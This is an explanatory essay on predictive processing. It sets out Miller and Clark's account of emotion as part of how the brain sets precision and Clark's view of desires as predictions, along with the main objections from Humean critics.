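# Andy Clark and Mark Miller on emotion, desire and agency in the predictive mind

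## Predictive processing and the signals of the body

Predictive processing is a theory in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind that says the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals and works to reduce the mismatch between those predictions and the signals it gets. The theory applies most naturally to perception, and its supporters have extended it to the control of movement. Emotion and desire are harder to explain. A person can predict rain without minding whether it rains, so prediction alone does not seem to explain why people feel or want anything.

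In *Happily Entangled*, a 2018 article in *Synthese*, Mark Miller and Andy Clark argue that emotion is part of how the brain predicts, and that thinking depends on tight co-ordination between the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and the structures beneath it. In *Beyond Desire?*, a 2020 article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* that he wrote alone, Clark argues that desires are themselves a kind of prediction. Miller has since written about desire in Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld's *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024).

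Clark is Professor of Cognitive Philosophy at the University of Sussex. Before he turned to prediction, he was best known for the "extended mind", the idea that a notebook or a phone can count as part of a person's mind, which he and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Miller is a philosopher of cognition who teaches at the University of Toronto and does research at Monash University in Australia. He did his doctorate at Edinburgh under Clark, according to the notes to his interview on the Secular Dharma Foundation Podcast. His thesis, *Entangled Predictive Brain* (2018), has much the same theme as the joint article. Researchers who study the predictive mind tend to look only at the brain, and Miller argues that emotion is a good reason to include the living body too.

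### Prediction and error

In an older account of perception, which the vision scientist David Marr made standard, processing runs from the outside in. Light reaches the eye, early stages of processing pick out edges and blobs, later stages assemble these into surfaces, and the brain ends up with a three-dimensional model of the scene. Clark's 2015 introduction to predictive processing, *Embodied Prediction*, describes the theory as a reversal of this account. The brain already has a generative model, an internal model of what causes its sensory signals, and uses it to predict those signals. The information that travels inward from the senses is the prediction error, the difference between the predicted signal and the one received.

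"Prediction" here includes unconscious guesses, and much of it is guessing what is in front of the eyes now rather than what will happen later.

The generative model has layers. To predict the marks on a printed page, for example, a reader's brain needs expectations about sentences, which generate expectations about words, then letters, and finally lines and curves. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and receives prediction errors back from it. The higher layer changes its guess only if an error persists. The system learns as recurring errors gradually change the model itself.

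In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built an early demonstration of predictive processing. They gave a layered artificial neural network small patches of natural images and trained it only to predict, at each level, the activity one level down. The connections began with random strengths, but after training, some units behaved like cells in the visual cortex. They even reproduced end-stopping, in which a cell fires strongly at a short line and less strongly as the line gets longer. This is puzzling if the cell is a line detector, because a longer line should then produce a stronger response. In the network, the strong firing was an error signal. Natural scenes mostly contain long edges, so the higher level had learned to predict them, and a short line went against that prediction. The result was only a proof of concept, since a network can reproduce an effect found in the cortex without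 working as the cortex does.

A brain that passes on only its prediction errors can still keep the rest of the information it receives. Clark illustrates this with a game in which one player describes from memory a room that only the other player can see. The first player begins with a vase of yellow flowers on a table. If the flowers are some other colour, the second player objects only to the colour, and the first player tries red. The short objection carries a good deal of information because silence about everything else confirms the vase and the table. Mathematically, the error is the signal minus the prediction, so adding the error to the prediction gives back the whole signal.

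Video compression saves bandwidth on a similar principle, by storing only what differs from the previous frame. Clark drew the comparison in a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (2023), *Andy Clark on the Extended and Predictive Mind*, and offered some evidence that the brain economises in this way. Well-predicted inputs cause less neural activity than surprising ones, and connections running from higher areas down towards the senses seem to outnumber those running inward by at least four to one. Both facts fit the theory, but each could have other explanations. For example, fatigue also makes neurons respond less to a repeated input.

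### Precision

A brain needs to give some errors more weight than others. A shape glimpsed in fog, for example, should change a person's mind less than the same shape seen in daylight. In predictive processing, this weighting depends on precision, which is the estimated reliability of a signal or a prediction. Mathematically, precision is the inverse of variance, so a source whose readings vary widely has low precision. Clark compares precision to the volume control on an error signal, because the higher the precision, the more the error affects what happens next.

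Suppose that the brain predicts a heart rate of 70 beats per minute, with a precision of 1, while the signal from the body indicates 100, with a precision of 4. The best estimate is an average in which each figure counts in proportion to its precision:

(1 × 70 + 4 × 100) ÷ (1 + 4) = 470 ÷ 5 = 94

Now swap the precisions, so that the prediction has 4 and the signal has 1:

(4 × 70 + 1 × 100) ÷ (4 + 1) = 380 ÷ 5 = 76

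Both cases have the same prediction, the same signal and therefore the same error of 30 beats. They differ only in how much the error changes the estimate. When the brain trusts the signal, its estimate moves four fifths of the way towards it, or 24 beats, and it registers a racing heart. When the brain trusts the prediction, its estimate moves only one fifth of the way, or 6 beats, and it registers a heart rate close to normal.

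This is the standard rule for combining two independent sources whose errors follow a bell curve. The estimate depends only on the ratio of the precisions, so precisions of 10 and 40 would also give 94. According to the theory, something like this weighing happens at every layer at once.

The brain also has to estimate precision, and it can get the estimate wrong, as in the hollow mask illusion. A joke-shop mask seen and lit from behind looks like a face that bulges outward, although the eyes supply good evidence that it is hollow. Experience with faces has made the brain expect an outward-facing one so strongly that the expectation overrides this evidence. Clark told Carroll that autistic people are slightly less prone to the illusion, and suggested that their sensory signals may carry more weight relative to their expectations.

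The theory also uses changes in precision to explain attention. Attending to something means giving more weight to the signals coming from it. Miller and Clark's argument about emotion depends on what sets these weights, and in particular on the role of structures below the cortex.

### Two ways to remove an error

When a prediction and a signal disagree, the brain can revise the prediction. This is perception, as in the heart-rate example when the estimate moved from 70 to 94. The person could also sit down and rest until their heart slowed to closer to 70, which would reduce the error by changing the signal to fit the prediction. According to active inference, the part of the theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, all action works this way.

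Clark borrows an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper can fill a basket to match a list, or write a list to match what is already in the basket. Action is like filling the basket, because it changes the world to fit a prediction, while perception is like writing the list, because it changes the prediction to fit the world.

Clark gave Carroll the example of reaching for a can of Coke, in which a prediction does the job of a motor command. The brain predicts the sensations that would come from the arm if it were already on its way to the can, rather than first working out which muscles to contract. Because the arm is still, those sensations don't arrive, which produces a prediction error. Reflex circuits in the spinal cord then move the arm in whatever way reduces the error, and by the time the error is gone, the hand is at the can.

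On the more traditional account of movement, the brain needs an inverse model, which starts from the desired result and calculates the commands that would produce it. That calculation is hard because a hand can get to a can by many different routes, each involving many muscles. Active inference does not require this calculation. The brain specifies what the movement should feel like, and reflexes control the muscles. Clark finds some support for this in anatomy. The descending connections in the motor cortex look much like the connections that, on this theory, carry predictions in the visual cortex. If the motor cortex issued commands while the visual cortex analysed inputs, one would expect the wiring of one to be roughly the reverse of the other. Clark concedes that a brain without an inverse model must have learned the right expectations about movement beforehand, which shifts much of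 the difficulty to learning.

In the reaching example, the brain has excellent evidence that the arm is not moving. By the arithmetic above, if that evidence has high precision, the brain should drop its prediction of a moving arm and conclude that the arm is at rest. The error would vanish, but the person would never get the can. So the evidence of stillness has to have low weight throughout the reach.

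Some people describe this as the brain lying to itself. The philosopher Wanja Wiese (2017) defends a careful version of that view, on which systematic misrepresentation makes action possible. Part of his case is that active inference explains some puzzling findings about how people sense their own movements. People find it hard to tickle themselves, and when they try to match a force that someone has just applied to their finger, they tend to press too hard, as if their own push felt weaker than it was. Both findings make sense if the brain turns down the signals that its own actions produce.

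Clark prefers to call it "targeted disattention". He told Carroll that the brain stops attending to the information that the arm is still, rather than denying it, so that the prediction can bring about the movement. Similarly, he said, an athlete does better to concentrate on how a stroke should feel than on where the arm is. He added that the two descriptions are probably equivalent and that the mathematics is identical.

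The mathematics may be identical, but the descriptions differ over whether anything in the brain is false. Disattention does not settle this, because it explains why the prediction of movement outweighs the evidence that the arm is still, but not exactly what is predicted. If the prediction is that the arm is moving now, it is false until the arm moves, and Wiese has a point. In *Embodied Prediction*, though, Clark calls motor prediction "subjunctive", meaning that it concerns the sensations that would follow if the person were making the movement. Such a prediction can be true while the arm is at rest. But then it is less clear why it should move the arm, since people often consider what would happen if they acted in some way, without acting. *Beyond Desire?* is largely about what picks out the predictions that lead to action.

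### The world, the limbs and the inside of the body

The sensations in the reaching example belong to proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body. Proprioception lets people touch their noses with their eyes shut. Exteroception is the sensing of the outside world, for instance through sight and hearing. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, including heartbeat, hunger and thirst.

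On this theory, the brain predicts all three kinds of signal in the same basic way, but the predictions do different jobs. Only proprioceptive predictions act directly as motor commands, because reflexes fulfil them. Predicting the sight of a red flower triggers no comparable reflex.

Interoceptive predictions matter most for feeling and wanting because they concern whether the organism is in a fit state to survive. Clark told Carroll that the brain predicts the body will always have enough water and glucose, and that it prompts action long before either runs short. Thirst therefore starts well before there is any real danger. A drink has no physiological effect for about 20 minutes, but the drinker feels better at once, so the relief must also be a kind of prediction. Clark took the example from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett.

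The brain can "predict" enough water even when a person lost in a desert is quite sure there won't be enough. The prediction is a prior, an expectation the system brings to the evidence, and in this case it is a standing one that contrary evidence does not simply overwrite. Clark's other example is a fish, which in a broad sense predicts that it will be in water because everything it does presupposes this.

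Signals from inside the body can also change how the outside world looks. When experimenters use false feedback to make people think their hearts are beating faster than they are, a neutral face can look angry or worrying to them. This suggests that the brain uses the state of the body as evidence about the person's surroundings. The finding does not yet amount to a theory of emotion, because judging someone else's face is different from feeling an emotion oneself.

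### How settled the theory is

Predictive processing remains contested. Clark himself calls the evidence for it "substantial but importantly incomplete". One difficulty is that the name covers several theories, which Kiverstein and colleagues describe as a family. In the version set out above, only errors travel inward, but Michael Spratling has developed models that keep the same key principles and route predictions and errors differently. An experiment that counts against one version may therefore not count against another.

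Its supporters also argue for it in different ways. Friston starts from what any living thing must do to persist, and derives the reduction of error from that. Clark starts from evidence about how brains perceive and move, an approach he calls the low road. He describes himself as an apologist for Friston, but someone could accept his low road while doubting that the principle holds for everything alive.

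Another dispute is over how much of the mind the theory can explain. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) argue that it cannot explain agency completely while relying on very few kinds of mental state. *Beyond Desire?* tries to do both, so the objection applies directly to it.

*Happily Entangled* and *Beyond Desire?* both assume, without trying to prove it, that the brain works by prediction, and examine whether such a brain could feel and want things. Their arguments about a predictive brain could therefore hold even if the theory is wrong about real brains.

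## Emotion as part of prediction

*Happily Entangled* is mainly about how the brain sets precision, the weight it gives to a signal or a prediction. Miller and Clark argue that the body's state helps set precision through structures beneath the cortex, and that emotion is part of this process. A person would then perceive what is around them and why it matters at the same time, rather than working out the facts first and reacting afterwards.

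### Precision and bodily need

The argument begins with the claim that precision has to depend on what the body needs and what the person is ready to do. On a busy street, a hungry person tends to notice the bakery, while someone late for a train notices the clock, even though much the same light reaches both. If the brain weighted signals only by their clarity, hunger and hurry would not affect what people notice.

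Miller and Clark also want to answer a worry about predictive processing itself. Without an account of how the brain sets precision, precision becomes a "magic modulator" that theorists can adjust to fit any behaviour. In the earlier heart-rate example, theorists can fit any estimate between the predicted rate and the rate the signal indicates by choosing the right ratio of precisions, so the theory explains none of these estimates until someone can work out the ratio in advance.

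Kanai, Komura and colleagues (2015), in *Cerebral hierarchies*, suggest what might determine the ratio. In their model, the brain estimates a source's precision from the errors that the source produces. The estimate falls when the squared errors add up to more than the brain expected, and rises when they add up to less. Precision therefore depends on something researchers could in principle measure. But the rule has no term for hunger or danger, so it captures how reliable a signal is but not how much it matters. A faint rustle in the grass is poor evidence of a snake, yet someone who is afraid of snakes will attend to it.

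Madeleine Ransom and colleagues made this objection in *Affect-Biased Attention and Predictive Processing* (2020). They argue that things people associate with reward or punishment can capture attention even when the brain expects poor information from them, and that Miller and Clark's account does not solve this problem. A defender could reply that predictions about action also have precision, so fear raises the weight of the prediction "I am backing away" rather than the weight of the rustle. That may be right, but precision would then have to represent both reliability and urgency, and it is not obvious that one quantity can represent both.

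Hunger changes how the brain responds to what an animal sees. Christian Burgess and colleagues (2016) recorded from the visual system of mice that had learned which images signalled food. When the mice were hungry, a higher visual area responded more strongly to the food images than to others, and the difference disappeared once they had eaten their fill. The primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, showed no such bias. The study supports the claim that bodily need affects how the brain handles signals, but it does not show that need does this by changing the brain's estimate of how reliable those signals are.

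### No separate emotional brain

Miller and Clark argue that the cortex and the older structures beneath it influence each other continuously, so that what either is doing at any moment depends partly on the other. Clark calls this "continuous reciprocal causation". When two people dance together, for example, each adjusts to the other while both are moving, and it can be hard to say which of them produced a particular turn. Miller and Clark therefore reject the familiar picture in which the cortex does the thinking and the older structures produce emotions and urges that the cortex then has to manage.

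The article draws on the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, who has long argued that emotion and cognition do not occupy separate parts of the brain. One of his examples is the amygdala, which popular accounts often describe as the fear centre. In 2010, he and Ralph Adolphs disputed the influential view that a fast route beneath the cortex carries a crude picture of a threat to the amygdala before the cortex has identified it. They argued that emotionally important information takes many routes at once, and that the cortex has a large part in working out what matters. In Burgess's mice, too, the connections from the amygdala to the higher visual area showed an even stronger preference for food images than the visual area itself.

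### The pulvinar

Miller and Clark suggest that precision is set by the pulvinar, the largest part of the primate thalamus. The thalamus lies deep in the brain, and most sensory signals pass through it on their way to the cortex. Pessoa had already argued that the pulvinar helps to co-ordinate how the brain processes emotionally important sights, and Kanai and colleagues had linked it to precision.

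Kanai and colleagues first set out what a brain structure would need to do to set precision. It would have to collect prediction errors from large regions of the cortex and send connections back to the same regions. It would also have to strengthen or weaken the output of the cells that signal errors, and reach pairs of areas that communicate with each other so that it could balance their errors. The pulvinar fits this description well. For every direct connection between two cortical areas, there seems to be a parallel route through the pulvinar.

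The pulvinar's good wiring shows only that it could do the job, so Kanai and colleagues also cite recordings from monkeys that had to judge a visual display and could opt out of a trial for a smaller reward. About 30% of the pulvinar neurons fired more when the monkeys behaved as if they were sure, whatever they had seen. These neurons fired less before a monkey opted out, even when the display was equally clear. When the experimenters silenced the neurons with a drug, the monkeys opted out more often but judged the display as accurately as before.

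The last result is awkward for the theory. If the pulvinar sets the weight of visual evidence, silencing it should change what the monkeys see and make them somewhat less accurate. Perhaps these neurons register confidence without controlling the weights. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (2024) reports a similar pattern in two macaques that moved their eyes to targets of a particular colour. When the pulvinar was silenced on one side of the brain, the monkeys tended to avoid targets on the opposite side of space, especially when stimuli on both sides competed. They could still tell the colours apart about as well as before. This fits Miller and Clark's account better than a purely perceptual theory, because their account also covers how the brain selects actions.

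An experiment on mice by Furutachi, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, comes closer to a direct test. For five days, mice ran along a virtual corridor whose walls showed two striped patterns in a fixed order. On the sixth day, a new pattern replaced the last one in a tenth of the runs. Cells in the primary visual cortex responded more strongly to the new pattern while it was unexpected than after the mice had got used to it. The experimenters then used light to suppress the pulvinar's input to these cells. Responses to unexpected patterns fell, while responses to expected ones did not change significantly, so in mice, at least, the pulvinar helps to amplify responses to surprising sights.

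It is doubtful whether the amplification had anything to do with emotion, because its strength did not vary with the size of the mice's pupils, a common sign of arousal. Furutachi and colleagues also showed the mice the same new pattern at two places where the animals expected different things. Under standard predictive processing, a cell that signals the difference between prediction and input should respond differently in the two places, but the responses were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers concluded that the brain amplifies the unexpected input itself. Something like precision could still be involved, but the cells do not seem to signal errors in the usual sense.

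Some evidence suggests that information about the body reaches the pulvinar. *The dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus and the pulvinar as essential partners*, a 2023 review, describes work on ferrets in which the rhythms linking the pulvinar to the cortex changed with the animals' level of arousal. In *Inter- and intrahemispheric sources of vestibular signals to V1* (2025), 258 of 355 pulvinar neurons in mice responded when the experimenters rotated the animals in the dark. But arousal and balance are quite different from hunger and fear. A stronger test would compare the pulvinar's influence on the cortex in hungry and well-fed animals looking at the same food.

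In *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors*, Hou, Pizzuti and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex. It connects with almost the whole cortex, and its connections do not weaken with distance as direct links between cortical areas do. Hou and colleagues suggest that the thalamus may adjust signals locally while the claustrum works across the whole cortex. Their argument also rests largely on anatomy, and they present it as a proposal to test. Miller and Clark could accept it with little change to their account, which needs some structure below the cortex to help set precision but does not need that structure to be the pulvinar.

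### Readiness to act

The last step of the argument concerns action. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek argues that the brain prepares several actions at once and lets them compete while evidence is still coming in, rather than first working out what is there, then deciding what to do, and only then preparing the movement. He calls this affordance competition. An affordance is an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer, such as a cup within reach.

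Miller and Clark cite recordings by Eiji Hoshi and Jun Tanji, who trained monkeys to wait for a cue telling them which hand to reach with. Before the cue came, activity in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, matched possible movements of either hand. Such findings suggest that the brain keeps both options ready, but an average over many trials could look the same if the monkeys prepared one movement on some trials and the other on the rest. Brian Dekleva and colleagues (2018) recorded many premotor neurons at once to follow single trials in a task with two possible targets, and found only one plan at a time. Cisek's theory could still be right if the competition takes place elsewhere in the brain, but the evidence for simultaneous plans is weaker than it first seemed.

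Miller and Clark connect this competition with emotion by drawing on the Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda, who understood emotions as changes in readiness to act. Fear, for example, involves readiness to get away, and anger readiness to oppose someone. If a feeling reflects this readiness, and bodily need influences which competing action gets the most weight, then affect helps determine what a person perceives and does.

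The argument has a gap, because something can report a state without affecting it. A fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank but does not add any. To close the gap, Miller and Clark need evidence that altering people's sense of their own bodily state changes what they perceive or do. The false heartbeat studies mentioned earlier, which Clark also describes in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (2019), offer some. In an experiment of this kind by Marcus Gray and colleagues (2007), 12 people in a brain scanner rated faces while listening to true or false heartbeat sounds. False feedback of a faster heartbeat made neutral faces seem more emotionally intense.

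The experiment had a small sample of twelve people. They heard a false heartbeat, but their own hearts had not sped up, so the experiment shows the effect of a belief about the body rather than of signals from the heart. The participants may also have inferred that the face was alarming because they believed their hearts were racing, without the face looking any different to them. Even so, the apparent state of the body affected a judgement about the world, which is the direction of influence Miller and Clark need.

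### Part of prediction, or an influence on it

Miller's thesis makes the strong claim that the body makes a "constitutive contribution" to prediction, meaning that it is part of the process and does not merely affect it. Continuous two-way influence does not establish this. The heart and lungs affect each other continuously, but breathing is not part of the heartbeat. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa call inferring constitution from close interaction the coupling-constitution fallacy, an objection they first raised against Clark's theory of the extended mind.

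Miller and Clark could make a better argument. Precision is part of prediction by definition, because the brain can't combine a prediction with a signal without weights. If structures that respond to the body's needs set those weights, they are doing some of the predicting. This would make the processes behind emotion part of prediction, provided that the claims about the pulvinar, or something like it, are true. It would not show that the feeling is also part of prediction, because on Frijda's view the feeling is an awareness of readiness, and a brain might set its weights in the same way without that awareness.

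Miller and Clark call their account a speculative "story sketch". They also answer a referee who questioned whether it needed predictive processing. The question is fair because the loops between cortex and sub-cortex, and the competition between actions, can be described without it. Predictive processing adds the claim that the loops estimate how much weight each signal and prediction should have. Adding the theory is therefore justified only if researchers can find those estimates and show that they change with bodily need.

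### Why feelings are good or bad

Even if the argument works, it does not explain valence, the goodness or badness of a feeling. A person may be just as ready to run towards a friend as away from a dog, so readiness to act does not determine valence. Neither does precision, because people can give great weight to both good and bad news.

The obvious way to fill the gap is to say that prediction errors feel bad and successful predictions feel good. But people enjoy jokes, magic tricks and difficult puzzles, all of which depend on error, and are often bored by things they can predict perfectly. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, propose that valence depends on how error is changing. Their measure is free energy, which under simplifying assumptions amounts to prediction error weighted by precision. If F is free energy and t is time, then

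valence = −dF/dt

so a feeling is good when free energy is falling and bad when it is rising. Suppose that one person's error goes from 90 to 70 to 50, while another's goes from 5 to 10 to 15. The first person still has more than three times as much error as the second. But their error is falling by 20 at each step, which gives a valence of +20, while the second person's is rising by 5, which gives −5. The first person should feel better.

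Joffily and Coricelli also use how quickly the change in error speeds up or slows down. When error falls faster and faster, as in 90, 80, 50, they call the state hope. When it falls more and more slowly, as in 90, 60, 50, they call it happiness. Error that rises faster and faster is fear, and error that rises more and more slowly is unhappiness. Relief comes when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise. These definitions leave out what an emotion is about, so they couldn't distinguish shame from fear if both followed the same curve, which they could.

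Valence is also useful on this theory, because a rise in error suggests that the world has changed and that the brain should learn faster from new evidence. Joffily and Coricelli tested this in a simulation of a slot machine whose chance of paying out changed without warning. A simulated player that used valence to adjust its learning kept up with the changes about as well as one that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was, and it needed a simpler model. The result shows that the signal could be useful, but the simulation involved no people, so it does not show whether the signal has anything to do with human feelings.

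Van de Cruys, in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (2017), adds that people come to expect a certain rate of progress. Someone walking down a street constantly reduces small errors without feeling much. On his account, strong emotion comes when error falls faster or more slowly than expected. If the first person in the example had expected their error to fall by 25 at each step, a fall of 20 would be disappointing.

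Miller took up the idea in later chapters of his thesis and in work with Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld, who call these changes "error dynamics". In *How mood tunes prediction* (2020), they suggest that a person's overall sense of how the day is going reflects how that person expects error to change. Miller also argues that the rate of change helps tune precision. If things are going worse than expected, the person has reason to trust current predictions less and give new evidence more weight. This link to precision gives *Happily Entangled* the account of valence it lacked.

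The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Van de Cruys cites a study in which people named the ink colour of words that spelled out a different colour. The mismatch was unpleasant, but resolving it left people in a more positive state than an easy word did. He also cites evidence that monkeys preferred to find out early how large their reward would be, although knowing did not change it. Both results fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler ideas that success is pleasant and that animals value information.

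Chronic pain is a harder case. A toothache that stays equally bad all day produces a steady error, which should feel neutral on Joffily and Coricelli's definition. Van de Cruys can say that it feels bad because the sufferer expects the error to fall and it doesn't. But he also thinks that people learn how fast to expect error to fall, so the bad feeling ought to fade after enough days of pain. He allows that genes may partly fix the expected rate. That might solve the problem, but only if the body goes on expecting relief that never comes.

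A similar problem arises when a patient who has been waiting for test results learns that the illness is serious. Their uncertainty falls sharply, but they feel much worse. A natural reply is that the news also creates a large error at another level, because the patient expects to be healthy and to see their children grow up. Van de Cruys replies similarly about lottery winners who have always been poor. They may have come to expect poverty, but they also expect to be well fed and to provide for their families, so they have no reason to refuse the money. However, someone who already knows how a person feels can usually find an error whose rise or fall matches the feeling. This is the magic modulator worry again, applied to the choice of error rather than the choice of precision.

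To avoid it, researchers would have to measure the errors separately and predict the feeling from them. Van de Cruys acknowledged in 2017 that there was no direct neural evidence for the computations he proposed. Such measurements are still difficult because, according to Hou and colleagues in 2026, neuroscientists have not settled whether the signals they call prediction errors are leftover differences between prediction and input, amplified sensory features or a more general response to surprise.

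## Desire and choice as forms of prediction

Feeling good or bad is different from wanting something. A person lying in a warm bath can feel very good and want nothing more. On the Humean theory of motivation, a common view in philosophy named after David Hume, wanting is a separate kind of mental state, and action needs both a belief and a desire. Someone who drinks a glass of water wants to quench their thirst and believes that water will do it. Someone else may have the same beliefs but not drink, because they aren't thirsty. Modern defenders of the theory often use "desire" broadly, to cover approval and a sense of duty as well as urges.

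Beliefs and desires also differ in what should happen when they fail to match the world. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none should change the belief, while someone who wants milk there has a reason to go to the shop. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. An opponent of the Humean theory can accept the difference but deny that it requires two kinds of state, since a single kind might sometimes change to fit the world and sometimes lead the person to change it. Clark defends a view of this sort in *Beyond Desire?*.

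### The dark room problem

If all a brain does is reduce prediction error, it is hard to see why anyone would leave a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unexpected happens. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that this is a serious problem and that the proposed solutions either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation.

Hunger alone doesn't explain why a brain that minimizes prediction error would leave a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote Klein's description of what would happen: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A brain that predicts worsening hunger, and gets it, has made no error. Hunger produces an error only if the brain keeps predicting being well fed as the stomach empties.

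When Carroll put the problem to him, Clark answered that the brain has a standing prediction that the body has enough water and glucose. Drinking relieves thirst immediately, although the water takes about 20 minutes to act. This is good evidence that a forecast helps to control thirst, because if thirst simply tracked the body's lack of water, it would last until the water acted. It is weaker evidence that thirst is itself a forecast, because a Humean can say that the desire to drink fades once the brain expects the water to take effect.

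In a later reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" that meets every bodily need, with a drip and a thermostat, and doubt that anyone would stay. Clark's answer to boredom is curiosity. He told Carroll that a predictive brain with nothing else to do will look for errors it can reduce, so a person stuck in a dull room might start drawing on the walls. He cited work by Rosalyn Moran that compared simulated learners. Those driven by reward often solved a problem sooner but settled for a shallow solution, while those driven by prediction kept exploring and did better overall once the researchers also gave them a goal. Because the researchers supplied that goal, the simulation supports the value of curiosity but doesn't explain where goals come from.

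Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), make the case for curiosity more formally. Leaving the room increases error for a while, but what the person learns outside reduces it in the long run. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long run is. A terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with little time left to use what it teaches, and people replay songs they know by heart. Besides long-run error, Clark (2018), in *A nice surprise?*, appeals to the way evolution has structured each species in advance and to cultural practices that encourage people to seek novelty. These additions make the explanation more believable but less simple.

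### One state with two jobs

*Beyond Desire?* begins from the account of movement described earlier, in which the brain predicts the sensations of an action and reflexes make the prediction true. Clark extends this account to desires, which he argues are webs of priors that shape the brain's more specific predictions, some of which can bring about action. For example, a woman may expect to be someone who keeps fit, and to run on Tuesdays. On a Tuesday evening these expectations lead to predictions about putting on her shoes, and eventually to predictions about her feet and hands, which reflexes fulfil. A standing desire like hers is a prior that she has even while asleep, and it becomes an active prediction when she gets up to run.

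The same state is like a belief because it represents what would happen if she acted, and like a desire because it helps to make that happen. How strongly it motivates her depends on its precision relative to other predictions. This may explain why people can imagine an action without performing it. When someone who is sitting down imagines running, the imagined run has too little precision to override the evidence that they are sitting. The strength of this explanation depends on the account of what sets precision, which is the subject of *Happily Entangled*.

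Clark has described the content of these predictions in different ways. In a 2017 passage quoted by Sun and Firestone, he describes the desire to drink as a prediction "that I am drinking a glass of water now". A footnote in *What do predictive coders want?* raises a problem for this wording. If people perceive whatever their brains currently predict, a thirsty person would have to hallucinate drinking to reach for the glass. In *Beyond Desire?*, the prediction is about what the person would sense if they acted, which avoids that result.

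Clark believes that giving up the division between belief and desire leaves a "richer landscape" for thinking about agency, control and choice. He draws on Giovanni Pezzulo, Francesco Rigoli and Karl Friston (2015), who reject a sharp division between reflexes, habits and deliberate action. They argue that all three use the same basic machinery, with successive layers of prediction that take in more of the context. A commuter usually drives to work with little thought, because repetition has given the routine high precision. When the road is closed, predictions about other routes and their travel times get more weight, and the commuter starts to plan.

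Self-control then looks more like a shift in what a person gives weight to than like reason holding back appetite. A person firmly committed to a diet gives less weight to the expected taste of cake and more to signals and actions that involve healthier food. Clark's *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention* (2017) treats voluntary attention similarly. When two films play on top of each other, a viewer can choose which to follow, even if both are equally clear. Clark traces the choice to a change in the viewer's beliefs, which now include a prediction of seeing one film. This prediction gives more weight to the signals from that film.

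Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), object that this cannot explain a choice between options that are equal in every respect, like the proverbial donkey's choice between two bales of hay. If precision decides and is the same for both options, nothing favours either. Random noise in the brain might break the tie, but they reply that the options would then no longer be equal. That reply seems hasty, since one would expect noise to produce an arbitrary choice. Their related objection is harder to answer. People sometimes seem to act against their strongest desire, which is impossible if the strongest desire is by definition the prediction that determines action.

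### Optimism and triviality

Sun and Firestone mainly object that predictions about oneself explain too much. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and they give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had a similar difficulty when he tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. He said that people who talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" then explained nothing.

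In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that agents need optimistically biased predictions, and that evidence limits the bias. Placebos are one of their examples. Confident expectations of relief reduce pain, with effects that reach the spinal cord and vary with how confident the person is. If people expect too much, they are soon disappointed and trust later expectations less.

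They add that a state's direction of fit can change. A girl who sees herself as a maths whiz has something like a goal, which may lead her to work at the subject. If she finds that she isn't very good at it, she may revise her view of herself, and the same state now behaves like a belief. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the expectation of being fed. The Humean can also describe both cases, saying that the girl had a belief about her talent as well as an ambition, and that the striker wants justice more than food.

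In their second article, Sun and Firestone argue that appealing to optimism reintroduces desire, because whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what the person wants. Someone with ascetic tastes might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation rather than a feast. This argument is not decisive, because "optimistic" is the theorist's description of the prediction, and the ascetic's brain only needs to have the prediction and hold on to it. But the charge of triviality remains unless theorists can say which predictions a person holds on to before seeing what the person does. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that this is possible in principle, though they do not work through a case. They say that once theorists specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else should follow from the reduction of long-term error.

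Pessimism raises a different problem. Suppose someone going out for the evening predicts that he will drink too much, and asks his friends to stop him. If predictions make themselves true, this one should make him drink too much. Clark and his co-authors can reply that only precise predictions about the body's movements directly cause action, and his prediction about the evening is not one of these. This reply is reasonable, but it divides predictions into those that produce action and those that only inform it, which is close to the Humean division between desires and beliefs.

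### Changing one's mind about what to want

Klein makes this point in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), which Junker and colleagues summarise. A thirsty person who predicts "I drink water when I'm thirsty" but isn't drinking could remove the error by dropping the prediction. Predictive coding can explain why they drink instead only if the prediction resists revision. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, they should revise the prediction at once.

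Adding an exception, so that the prediction becomes "I drink water when I'm thirsty, unless it is contaminated", would not be enough, because people also refuse water during a religious fast or a protest, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Nobody is born knowing about fasts, so the person must have learned some of the exceptions, which means that the prediction was open to revision after all. Ordinary learning from evidence would not help either, because going thirsty for a long time would count as evidence against the prediction. On the Humean theory, a person who learns that the water is contaminated stops wanting to drink it, and doesn't have to change their other beliefs.

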